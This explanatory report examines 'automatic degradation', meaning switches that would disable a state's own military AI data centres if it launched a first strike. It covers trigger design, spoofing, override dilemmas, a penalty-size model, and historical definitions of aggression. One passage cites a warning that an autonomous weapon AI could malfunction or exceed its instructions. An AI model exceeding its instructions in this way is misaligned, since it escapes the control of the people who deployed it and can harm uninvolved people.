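# Agreeing on what triggers an automatic military penalty: why rival states find it hard

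## What automatic degradation is and why it needs an agreed trigger

An automatic degradation mechanism is a device or rule that locks, weakens or destroys a state's own assets when evidence shows that the state has broken a commitment. The assets might be weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure. The commitment could be any promise that matters to a rival, though the standard case is a promise not to strike first. The idea in this form comes from a February 2026 research paper on how the United States could reassure other countries if it gained AI far more powerful than theirs.

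The toy example in that paper is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detect a first strike by their owner. Suppose State A runs its most important military AI in a few data centres and promises State B that it will never launch a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. (The attack need not be nuclear. A cyberattack that left B's leaders unable to give orders to their own forces would qualify.) A then installs the switch. If the sensors detect a first strike by A, the data centres lose power and A has to fight without that AI.

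The trigger is the observable evidence that sets off the mechanism, together with the threshold that the evidence has to reach. The penalty is what A loses. A penalty such as cutting the power to a building is fairly easy to carry out, but agreeing on the trigger is hard because the two states need opposite assurances. B has to believe that the mechanism will activate if A cheats, and A has to believe that it won't activate if A complies. If A designs the trigger alone and B thinks it is a sham, A ends up with a dangerous device on its own territory and B is as frightened as before.

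### Why a state might accept a penalty on itself

A government would set up its own data centres this way only if it feared something worse, in this case preventive war, which a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Suppose B's leaders expect AI to give A a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. B then has some chance of success if it fights today, but none if it waits.

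In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller calls preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks. Besides using missiles, attackers could sabotage chip factories or power lines, break into computer networks, or assassinate researchers. Katzke (2025) concludes from the same logic that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing towards it, then the race itself raises the risk of a great-power war.

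To take away B's motive for attacking early, A needs to make a credible commitment, meaning a promise that B believes A will keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rates ways of making such commitments as probably the biggest single means of reducing the danger, but very difficult to create. A's promise is hard to believe because a government that planned to dominate B would make the same promise as one that didn't. Sanctions, lost allies and retaliation normally punish a broken promise, but they depend on other countries being strong enough to impose them, which a decisive strategic advantage would put in doubt. A penalty already built into A's own data centres doesn't depend on other countries' strength, at least if A can't secretly remove it.

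Cold War strategists worked out the case for making threats automatic. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the economist Thomas Schelling's "little black box", a device that would retaliate against an attack without waiting for anyone's decision. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing whether the other side's leaders have the nerve to carry it out. Automatic degradation applies the same idea to a device that penalizes its owner. A's government wouldn't choose to punish itself for a successful attack, and an automatic penalty means B doesn't have to rely on it to do so.

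Mueller accepts that exposing oneself to punishment for future misconduct can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes the punishment would hurt enough to deter. He doubts this would be easy to arrange for American AI, which is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private companies. The same doubt applies to the switch. If A could move its military AI to commercial data centres within the hour, B would learn very little from seeing the switch wired to the military ones. The switch also conflicts with defence, because every state wants its AI to survive an attack, and a switch that can turn it all off is a weak point that an attacker would look for.

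The case for the mechanism also depends on how real the danger is, which is in serious doubt. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it unlikely that AGI could give a state high confidence in a disarming first strike against a country that has deployed its nuclear forces sensibly. Submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would still make those forces hard to find, and nobody can rehearse such an attack in the real world. If B's leaders agree with Fearon, they have little reason to attack early, and A has little reason to make concessions to prevent an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, though they think it more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

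That last finding is mildly good news for the mechanism, since the switch would punish an attack by the leading state. In reply to the broader doubt, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can really do, which seems right. Even if Fearon is correct, B's generals may not believe him.

### From event to penalty

Suppose A fires forty missiles at B's radar stations and command posts. Sensors detect this event, with satellites registering the heat of the launches and seismometers registering the impacts. A decision rule then turns their readings into a yes or a no. The rule might be "yes, if two separate sensor networks report more than ten launches from A's territory within five minutes, and neither has reported a launch from B in the hour before". If the result is yes, the penalty follows and the data centres shut down, perhaps for a month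 or for good. The designers may also include an override, a power to stop the penalty after the evidence has met the trigger.

Each part can fail separately. The sensors may work perfectly while the rule requires them to measure the wrong thing, or A's engineers may have bypassed the switch even though the rule is sound.

The choice of sensors is political too. States have long used national technical means (their own satellites, radars and other sensors) to check whether a rival is complying with an agreement. A government can trust its own instruments, but it has much less reason to let a rival's instruments turn off its data centres. The rival may also not want to reveal how good those instruments are. So either the two sides build sensors that both trust, or one side takes the other's word.

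### Four questions for any trigger

Every arrangement of this kind has to answer the same four questions, whether the penalty is a dead data centre or a set of trade sanctions:

1. Which act counts as a violation?
2. What evidence shows that the act took place?
3. Who judges the evidence?
4. Who can stop the penalty?

Whether an attack counts as a first strike depends on its purpose, which satellites cannot photograph, so some cases are harder to classify than a launch of forty missiles. If A disables a single early-warning radar with a cyberattack, that could be the opening move of a war or espionage that went wrong. A might also fire because it sincerely believes that B's missiles are minutes from launch. Strategists call this preemption, as distinct from prevention, and Mueller notes that it may be legal where a preventive war usually is not. A's government would say that it had kept its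 promise. Autonomous weapons make classification harder still. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it hits might struggle to tell an accident from an order. If nobody in A's government ordered the attack, it is unclear whether A has broken its promise.

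Mueller observes that a precise red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it. A very exact trigger has the same problem. If the penalty applies only to "more than ten launches", A can fire ten without incurring it.

Some kinds of attack are much easier to trace to a state than others. Mueller thinks it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. An attacker that uses cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations may have a good chance of staying hidden. A trigger that relies on launch plumes and craters therefore covers the attacks that are easiest to prove, and it may push a state that wants to cheat towards attacks that are harder to prove.

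None of the obvious candidates for judge works well. If A judges its own conduct, B gets no reassurance. If B judges it, B can turn off A's data centres whenever it likes. A neutral panel needs time and access to secret data, and both states have to keep believing that it is neutral. A machine could apply a fixed rule, but somebody has to write the rule, and each side has a reason to push for one that relies on evidence it secretly knows how to fake.

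A's and B's worries conflict most directly over the override. If A's president can use it, B should assume that a president who has just started a war will do so. If nobody can, a run of faulty readings can disarm A. The closest legal parallel, the UN arrangement for automatically restoring sanctions on Iran, let the Security Council halt the process by adopting a resolution.

Having an override also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

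### False alarms, missed violations and spoofing

That shootdown is the kind of mistake A would fear most: a false alarm, in which the evidence meets the trigger although no violation took place. For example, suppose an ammunition depot in B explodes by accident. If the sensors classify the blast as a missile strike by A, A's data centres lose power.

B worries about a missed violation, where A breaks its promise but the evidence never meets the trigger. For example, A might cripple B's command network with an untraceable cyberattack and keep its own data centres running.

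Spoofing means faking evidence to set off the trigger or hiding evidence to avoid setting it off. B could feed forged launch signals into the sensor network an hour before its own attack, so that A's data centres are offline when the attack comes. A could jam the same sensors before launching a real strike.

Some invented numbers show why the two states will want different thresholds. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A launches a first strike and a 1 in 100 chance that the trigger goes off by mistake. Even if the trigger never misses a real attack, A will be innocent in about ten of every eleven cases in which it goes off. Now suppose a much stricter threshold cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 but misses half of all real attacks. A will then be innocent in only about one case in six. A would much prefer this second trigger, but if A did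 attack, B's survival would depend on a trigger with only an even chance of working.

A bigger penalty makes A's promise more believable, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful to A and gives B more to gain from spoofing. A would have good reason to demand stricter evidence in return, so the disagreement over the trigger would remain.

### Where the idea stands

No government appears to have adopted an automatic degradation mechanism or formally proposed one. It is a research proposal.

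The official proposal closest to automatic degradation is an American bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Unlike automatic degradation, the bill relies on an official's decision and targets dangerous AI systems, and an American attack on another country would not trigger it. The same difficulties arise even within one country, where courts can settle disagreements. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who activates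 such switches, what they shut off and when that would be justified.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. Their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. Still, the reported agreement is hard to reconcile with a machine that cuts the power to military data centres on its own. A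 switch with a human override would fit the agreement better but would reassure B less.

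## The 2026 proposal to disable a state's own assets after a first strike

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe automatic degradation in little more than a page, as the last of three mechanisms they call speculative. Most of their paper is about milder steps the United States could take to reassure rivals, such as appointing officials with a record of caution about using force or making the president consult Congress before a strike. They doubt these steps would fully satisfy a government that expected the United States to "trample" it, meaning to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its survival.

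They don't recommend building the switch. They think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should. They ask what a government could still offer if the milder steps had failed and preventive war looked likely.

### What A would lose, and for how long

Patell and Guest don't choose between AI systems, weapons and financial infrastructure as the assets to be disabled, but the choice matters a lot. An attack by A may fail if A loses its military AI in the first minutes, while losing its payment systems would hurt A's economy but leave its missiles working.

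According to a footnote in the 2026 proposal, a cruder switch on the power supply to American data centres may already exist. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has broken into American critical infrastructure and kept its access. Such a switch has no agreed trigger, so whoever controls it can use it for any reason.

The two states would also have to agree on how long the penalty lasts and whether it eases over time. A might lose its data centres for good, or lose all of them at once and get a tenth back each month. A temporary penalty makes a false alarm easier to survive, but an attacker can plan around it. If A expects to win in a week, it may be willing to go ninety days without its data centres.

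Patell and Guest cite the UN arrangement for restoring sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent. The Security Council can halt that restoration, but Patell and Guest aren't sure whether to copy this override, because an overwhelmingly strong state might find a way to use it to escape the penalty.

Whatever the two states decide, the switch has to stay attached to the AI systems that make A dangerous, and developers replace such systems quickly. A could train a new system in a building with no switch. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. They answer it in part by noting that a second set of systems takes money and time to build, so the switch discourages evasion a little even if nothing else does. They also suggest, much more tentatively, a wider trigger that would disable A's existing assets if A were caught building AI without the switch.

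The wider trigger would need a different kind of evidence. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch but not the software running inside an ordinary-looking warehouse. To rule out hidden systems, B might have to track large numbers of AI chips across A's territory.

Another possibility is an AI system that refuses to help build any successor that lacks the same restriction. Nobody knows how to make such a refusal last through many generations of systems. It would also conflict with a basic safety measure, since many researchers want to be able to change an AI system's goals if those goals turn out badly. And a technique for locking in respect for other countries' sovereignty could also lock in much worse goals.

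Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and limit what it does next. For military systems, they have not yet worked out how to stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out, or how a rival could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

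The proposal includes several checks for tampering at the factory. In one, inspectors would examine a random one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If A slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, so the other checks would still be needed.

### Two alternatives: escrow and active shields

Under an escrow arrangement, A would deposit something valuable with a neutral third party and lose it if A broke its promise. Money is a poor choice because A would eventually want it back and could attack the week after getting it. Patell and Guest think computing power is more promising. A could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as the promise lasts. If A attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, A could get its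 deposit back a fixed time after its AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate.

The size of the deposit is hard to settle. A deposit big enough to deter A might be politically impossible, and if AI makes A enormously rich, a sum that hurts today may be trivial by the time it matters. The deposit could grow with A's economy, or A could hand over things AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. A might also use its new weapons to take the deposit back. But if the host destroyed the deposit as soon as it saw an attack begin, A would have to strike its victim and the host at the same moment to recover it.

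Patell and Guest describe automatic degradation as a kind of escrow in which the mechanism itself holds the assets. This means A has no host to bribe or invade, but it also means nobody can look at a strange set of readings and decide to wait.

Active shields, an idea taken from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that their owner can't use to attack first. A lock inside the weapon opens only if sensors show that someone has attacked the owner. Governments already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, but those locks leave the government itself free to fire. For active shields to reassure B, they would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, and B would have to believe that A couldn't remove the locks or secretly build weapons without them. Automatic degradation is less demanding, at least on paper, because A can keep its ordinary weapons as long as losing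 the data centres would hurt enough to deter it from striking first.

### Faking an attack and hiding one

A degradation mechanism could use the same kind of lock as an active shield, with the logic turned round. The shield unlocks A's weapons when someone attacks A, while the degradation mechanism locks A's assets when A attacks someone. So the two invite opposite kinds of spoofing:

| | What A would try | What B would try |
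|---|---|---|
| Active shield on A's weapons | Fake an attack on itself, so that its weapons unlock | Hide its own attack, so that A's weapons stay locked |
| Automatic degradation of A's assets | Hide its own first strike, so that it keeps its assets | Fake a first strike by A, so that A loses its assets |

In a footnote, Patell and Guest consider whether it is easier for B to hide an attack from a shield or to fake an attack by A. To hide an attack, B may only need to jam the message that would unlock the shield. To fake one, B may need to forge a message with a valid cryptographic signature, which is probably harder. With radar, seismometers and other physical sensors, the order may be reversed. B would struggle to suppress every sign of a missile salvo, but a well-placed underground explosion might produce a convincing tremor. Signatures don't help much against a faked tremor, because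 they prove which seismometer sent the reading but not what caused it.

These possibilities make it harder to negotiate a trigger honestly. Suppose A's engineers have secretly found a way to hide a missile's exhaust from infrared satellites. A's negotiators will argue for a trigger based on those satellites. B's negotiators, whose engineers can imitate the tremor of an impact, will argue for seismometers. Neither side can admit why it prefers its proposal. Each will suspect the other of having such a trick, so B might reject a good sensor simply because A suggested it.

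A related worry is that one country might plant a hidden weakness in an agreed chip design. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency did this to two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie propose that the rivals design the device together and justify every choice, so that a choice with no good reason stands out. This should help against sabotaged equipment, but it helps less if one side has secretly learned how to fool equipment that hasn't been sabotaged.

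A narrower promise may be easier to agree on. Patell and Guest compare a ban on first strikes with geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. A machine enforcing the ban has to work out who started a war, while a geofenced weapon only has to work out its own location. Their example is a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, programmed to disable itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. A degradation mechanism could work in a similar way, with A losing its data centres if one of its armed drones crossed a particular line. B could still feed the drone false navigation signals, but the two sides would have much less to argue about.

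The test is simple, but it ignores the reasons for crossing the line. A would lose its data centres even if its drone crossed the line to answer an attack by B. A Minuteman III that can't enter enemy airspace can't retaliate, and retaliation is its main purpose. The test would also miss a cyberattack, which wouldn't cross the line.

Broader definitions also have gaps. The War Powers Consultation Act, an American bill of 2014, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to do so. The bill never became law, and it concerned Congress's say over wars, not how to reassure rivals. But as Patell and Guest note, a first strike with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a few days. A trigger with the same wording would not cover the attack that B fears most.

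Aarne and Petrie suggest that a drone controlled by a language model might be able to tell offence from defence well enough to refuse offensive missions. They rank this among their most speculative ideas. They aren't sure how the drone should classify a strike on weapons inside the enemy's own territory, though conquering that territory would clearly be offence.

### How large the penalty has to be

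Patell and Guest include a small mathematical model, adapted from earlier work by James Fearon and Robert Powell on signalling and war. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The model then runs in three steps:

1. A accepts a penalty of size m, which it will pay only if it breaks its promise.
2. B sees the size of m and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
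3. If B has waited, A obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

If A dominates B, an aggressive A gains V_D minus the penalty, while a restrained A gains nothing and still incurs the penalty. B loses V_B, which is larger than c, so B would rather fight now than be dominated later. If A holds back, both sides get zero.

At the last step, an aggressive A holds back only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the value it places on domination, V_D. If domination is worth 100 to A, the penalty must be at least 100. B can work this out too, so it waits if the penalty is large enough. Both kinds of A are then willing to agree to the penalty, because doing so saves them from a war.

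This means B learns nothing about A's intentions when A accepts. Suppose only a restrained A would accept the penalty. B would then trust any state that accepted, so an aggressive A would accept too, because even doing nothing afterwards is better for it than a war. B's safety therefore depends on the size of the penalty. Money that A spends up front is no use in this model, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being left in peace than a restrained one and will match any sum a restrained state would pay.

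The one exception is an aggressive A that expects to lose something by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B would catch up. If it expects this loss to be at least as large as the cost of war, and the penalty is at least V_D + c, it will refuse the penalty and accept a war now. B then learns what kind of state it faces, but only from the refusal that starts the war.

A's intentions may also change after it makes the promise, because a new government takes over or power changes the old one. If the chance of such a change is p, B expects to lose p × V_B by waiting and c by fighting. So B waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With c = 10 and V_B = 200, B would attack if it put the chance of a change above 5 per cent.

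The second condition assumes that a state which turns aggressive will attack despite the penalty, but if the first condition holds and m is at least V_D, the state should still hold back. The limit on p therefore matters mainly when the change also raises V_D, for instance because a new president wants domination far more than anyone expected when the two states set the penalty. It also matters if the new government finds a way to bypass the switch.

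In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) suggest a less restrictive way for a state to bind itself, though they write about threats rather than reassurance. In their model, a state decides in advance, by law or through an automated algorithm, what visible sacrifice it will make once it knows how determined it is to defend something. It stays free to fight or back down. When the state can't impose a heavy penalty on itself for backing down, this works better than staking its reputation on a threat, and it makes war less likely.

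The equivalent for a promise might be a law requiring A to tell B whenever A removed a restriction on its military AI. B would get some warning of a change in A's intentions, and no data centres would be shut down by mistake. But a government planning a surprise attack could ignore the law.

### When the trigger makes mistakes

In Patell and Guest's model, every violation triggers the penalty, and nothing else does. The extension below allows for errors. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

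Let d be the chance that the trigger goes off after a violation, and F the chance that it goes off without one, over the whole life of the promise. An aggressive A that attacks can expect V_D − dm. If it keeps its promise, it can still expect to lose Fm to false alarms. So it holds back only if

m ≥ V_D / (d − F).

A also has to prefer the mechanism to a preventive war. Keeping the promise costs it Fm on average and the war would cost it c, so it accepts the mechanism only if

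m ≤ c / F.

The penalty therefore has a floor, set by what deters A, and a ceiling, set by what A will accept. Take V_D = 100 and c = 10:

| Beliefs about the trigger | d | F | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agree that it is fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.05 | 118 | 200 |
| Both states agree that it is less reliable | 0.9 | 0.10 | 125 | 100 |
| A's view in a dispute | 0.9 | 0.07 | 120 | 143 |
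| B's view in the same dispute | 0.6 | 0.05 | 182 | 200 |

If both sides put the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, any penalty from about 118 to 200 works. At 10 per cent, no penalty works, because A would rather risk the war than accept a penalty large enough to deter it.

Together, the two conditions imply that a workable penalty exists only if d/F is at least 1 + V_D/c, a test that doesn't depend on the penalty. Here the minimum is 11, so the trigger must be at least eleven times as likely to go off after a violation as without one. If domination were worth 1,000 to A, the minimum would be 101. Small yearly risks also add up. With d at 0.9, a trigger with a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm each year would fall below the minimum of 11 in its ninth year.

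Disagreement alone can rule out a deal, even when each government sees a range of penalties that would work, because the two ranges may not overlap. In the last two rows of the table, A would settle for a penalty between 120 and 143, and B wants one between 182 and 200. A sharper dispute has the same result, but there disagreement isn't the only obstacle. If A believes that F is 0.10, it rejects any penalty above 100, while B, believing that d is 0.6 and F is 0.05, isn't reassured by anything below about 182. A's fear of false alarms would have prevented that deal anyway, since no penalty works at F = 0.10 even if B shared A's other beliefs.

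Both governments can be reasonable and still reach different estimates. A's estimate of the chance of a false alarm includes the chance that B will forge the evidence, while B knows, or at least claims, that it has no such plan. B's estimate of the chance of detection is low because B suspects that A's engineers know ways around the sensors.

An override can help if whoever holds it can tell real violations from false ones. Suppose a panel cancels four out of five false alarms but also mistakenly cancels one in three justified penalties. Applied to the first row of the table, this lowers F to 0.01 and d to 0.6, and widens the workable range to between about 169 and 1,000. If A's president holds the override and cancels every penalty, d falls to zero and no penalty deters.

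Adding a second sensor network could help fix the trigger if the two networks' errors were independent. With d = 0.9 and F = 0.05 for each network, requiring both to report an attack would then leave a range from about 124 to 4,000, while accepting a report from either would leave no range. But the errors aren't independent when each state runs one of the networks. A can keep its own network silent if both must report, and B can turn off A's data centres whenever it likes if either report is enough.

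Aarne and Petrie's proposed paired design for chips would have the same problem here. Two rival blocs each supply a security processor, and the device locks if the outputs don't match. That may be acceptable for a chip that both blocs want to keep running. But if A's military data centres used this design, B could lock them just by making its own processor give a different output.

### Whether A would care, and how sure B needs to be

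A state that is about to dominate every rival may not care about the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it affects everything they propose. Automatic degradation has an advantage against this problem because it takes away part of what makes A powerful. If A needs its data centres throughout the war, losing them also makes it less likely to win, so V_D falls. But AI might help A invent weapons that work without further help from AI. A could then strike with those weapons, lose the data centres and still win.

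The idea also assumes that automation makes a commitment more believable, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to intervene. All three experiments found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective if a machine would carry it out, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, though not the politicians, also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely. The experiments tested threats to attack others rather than promises to punish oneself, so they are indirect evidence at best.

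A might avoid some of the quarrel over triggers by choosing one alone and publishing it. Patell and Guest mostly write about steps that the United States could take by itself, and they leave joint arrangements to future research. The extension gives some support to this approach. If A found a trigger that it estimated had only a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would accept any penalty up to 500, far above the 182 that B demanded. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on the exact odds. But B would still need some reason to think that the trigger usually works, and it would wonder why A picked this one. A would also have to live with a huge penalty if its estimate was wrong.

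B might also refuse for strategic reasons. Aarne and Petrie distinguish "sovereignty guarantees", under which the leader promises not to threaten other states' security, from limits that stop anyone getting too far ahead. A leading state would much prefer to give the promise. A lagging state may push for the limits while it still has military and economic leverage, because if the leader later breaks its promise, the lagging state will be too weak to respond. One such limit would give each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI hardware. The blocs would not have to agree on evidence, but each would have to trust the other's judgement.

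A may worry that once rivals know it can bind itself, they could threaten it to extract promises that go well beyond leaving them alone. Patell and Guest list this among the questions that need more work.

The main reply to sceptics is that the mechanism could keep B from attacking even if B only half trusts it. B probably isn't certain that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample B. B may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

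The mechanism can be less reliable if B is unsure that A will get the advantage and want to use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c = 10 and V_B = 200, so B attacks if it puts the chance of being dominated above 5 per cent. If B is sure that A will get the advantage and try to use it, the mechanism has to stop A at least 95 per cent of the time. If B instead sees an even chance that the advantage is possible, an even chance that A gets it if so, and an even chance that A would then want to use it, B puts the chance of being dominated at 12.5 per cent without the mechanism. Stopping A 60 per cent of the time is then enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

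This is the most persuasive argument for the switch, although it applies only to a rival that is worried enough to consider war but not sure enough to demand near-certainty. If B's estimate had started below 5 per cent, B wouldn't have attacked anyway, and A would have exposed its data centres to false alarms without any benefit.

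## Attempts to define an aggressor, 1924 to 2010

A penalty triggered by a "first strike" needs a rule for deciding who attacked whom, and governments have tried to write one since the 1920s. In 1923 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, sent 29 states a draft treaty that made aggressive war an international crime, and about half favoured it. According to the Nuremberg judgment of 1946, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, the main objection was that it was difficult to define which acts counted as aggression.

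### The Geneva Protocol's test

The League of Nations' 1924 *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, usually called the Geneva Protocol, based its test for an aggressor on how a state had behaved before fighting began. It required states to take their disputes to a court, to arbitrators or to the League's Council. If fighting then broke out, Article 10 presumed the aggressor to be any state that had refused to do so, had ignored the resulting decision or had disobeyed the Council's interim orders, such as an order not to mobilize.

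Only a unanimous vote of the Council could overturn the presumption, and the votes of the quarrelling states didn't count. International bodies usually need agreement before they can impose a penalty. Here the Council needed agreement to prevent one, so a single member with no part in the quarrel could keep the presumption in force. (The UN arrangement on Iran later used a similar reversal.)

If neither presumption applied and the Council couldn't agree at once on the aggressor, it had to order an armistice. Any state that refused or broke the armistice became the aggressor. The Council then had to call for sanctions, and the other states' duty to impose them began immediately. But each state had to help only as far as its geography and armaments allowed, so the trigger was much more automatic than the penalty.

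The Protocol also treated a breach of the rules for a demilitarized zone as equivalent to going to war. It recommended such zones partly because they would make an aggressor easier to identify. The 2026 proposal applies the same idea in its geofenced drone.

Ramsay MacDonald, whose Labour government had helped to draft the Protocol, was still defending its test in the British Parliament three years later. According to Hansard, he called it "a simple test; no question of opinion", since everyone can see whether a government has agreed to arbitrate.

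The League's Assembly adopted the Protocol unanimously, but it never came into force (Omori, 2025). MacDonald lost office within weeks, and the Conservative government that followed rejected the Protocol in March 1925. Its Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, later told Parliament that the government had first tried to amend the Protocol but wanted so many changes that the result would have been a different document.

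Some of Britain's reasons for rejecting the Protocol had little to do with defining aggression. The Protocol required compulsory arbitration of many legal disputes, and Chamberlain argued that complying might take new laws in seven parliaments across the British Empire. Because the United States had stayed out of the League, Britain also feared that enforcing sanctions would end with its navy stopping American merchant ships. Canada gave the American absence as one of its own reasons for rejecting the Protocol. But Chamberlain also thought the definition itself was a mistake.

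### Chamberlain's objection

In the same debate, on 24 November 1927, MacDonald challenged Chamberlain to say what he meant by a war of aggression. Chamberlain refused, saying a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty". If governments fixed rigid tests for circumstances they couldn't foresee, he argued, they might one day have to condemn a state that everyone knew to be the victim, while a real aggressor would study the tests and take care to pass them.

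The 1924 Geneva Protocol's test for aggression could identify an innocent state as the aggressor or miss a guilty one. Suppose state B masses troops on state A's border under cover of an exercise, and A mobilizes in response, against the League Council's orders. If war follows, the Protocol presumes that A is the aggressor, whatever B was planning.

To show how a definition could be a signpost for the guilty, Chamberlain borrowed an example from Vittorio Scialoja, an Italian jurist who had helped to write the League's founding treaty. Scialoja thought that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill would arrange to be attacked. This is harder to guard against than spoofing, because the other state really did fire first and better sensors would only confirm it.

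Eight days earlier, Chamberlain had told Parliament that wars of aggression were easier to recognize than to define (Hansard, 1927). He wanted the League to judge each case once it knew the facts.

That solution depends on governments agreeing about who the aggressor is. A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1928, held by the National Library of New Zealand, cast doubt on the Geneva test by recalling that the great powers of Europe were accusing one another of aggression in July 1914. This example is at least as strong an objection to Chamberlain's position.

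MacDonald complained instead that loose wording would let a government sign an obligation to act against aggressors and then, when war came, claim that the conditions hadn't been met. B would have the same complaint if A judged its own conduct.

### Three later definitions

The Soviet Union wanted a list. It proposed one at the world disarmament conference in 1933, and a committee whose spokesman was the Greek jurist Nikolaos Politis revised it. That July the Soviet Union and ten other states signed the result in three conventions in London, which the former Nuremberg prosecutor Benjamin Ferencz reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*. The aggressor was whichever state was the first to do one of five things:

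1. declare war on another state;
2. invade its territory;
3. attack its territory, ships or aircraft with land, naval or air forces;
4. blockade its coasts or ports;
5. support armed bands that had invaded it, or refuse to act against them.

No political, military or economic consideration could excuse any of these acts, and the conventions set up no body that could decide otherwise. The report of Politis's committee, in Ferencz's collection, shows that it had considered settling doubtful cases by arbitration or by blaming whichever state refused to stop fighting and withdraw. The majority rejected both methods.

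Finland joined the system in January 1934. In November 1939 the Soviet Union accused Finnish artillery of shelling the Soviet village of Mainila, and invaded Finland a few days later. Finland denied the shelling, and historians generally think that the Soviet side staged it. If a rule blames whichever state acted first, an attacker can fake a bombardment to shift the blame. The League's Assembly condemned the invasion anyway. The list helped to show that the Soviet Union had broken its word, but it attached no penalty that might have stopped the attack.

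The UN General Assembly adopted its own definition in December 1974, as resolution 3314. Under Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the UN Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression. This means it is enough to establish aggression unless the Security Council decides that other facts outweigh it, such as the attack being too minor. The resolution lists typical acts of aggression, including bombardment and blockade, but the Council may add others.

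So the Security Council can excuse an act on the list or condemn one that isn't on it. Its voting rule also reverses that of the 1924 Geneva Protocol, under which a presumed aggressor could be cleared only by a unanimous vote of the League Council. Under the UN Charter, a finding of aggression needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so a permanent member such as the United States or China can block a finding against itself.

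The Kampala amendments of 2010 made aggression a crime that the International Criminal Court can try. They repeat the 1974 list but apply only to people who control or direct a state's actions, and only if the attack's character, gravity and scale make it a "manifest" violation of the Charter. This threshold was meant to keep small clashes and legally doubtful cases out of court. The amendments also exempt nationals of countries outside the court, including the United States, Russia and China.

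### Two hard cases

Suppose A's satellites and intercepted messages convince its leaders that B will launch its missiles within the hour. A destroys the missiles on the ground. In a second case, A's hackers secretly disable B's early-warning radars and nobody fires a shot. The four texts give very different results:

| Text | A strikes because it expects an attack | A's hackers disable B's radars |
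|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1924 | The Council must agree at once on the aggressor or order an armistice | The Council may investigate and order A to stop |
| London conventions, 1933 | A is the aggressor | The act isn't on the list |
| Resolution 3314, 1974 | It depends on how one reads the Charter, and on the Council | Possibly aggression, if the Council says so |
| Kampala amendments, 2010 | A's leaders probably escape conviction if their belief was sincere | It is unclear whether the violation is "manifest" |

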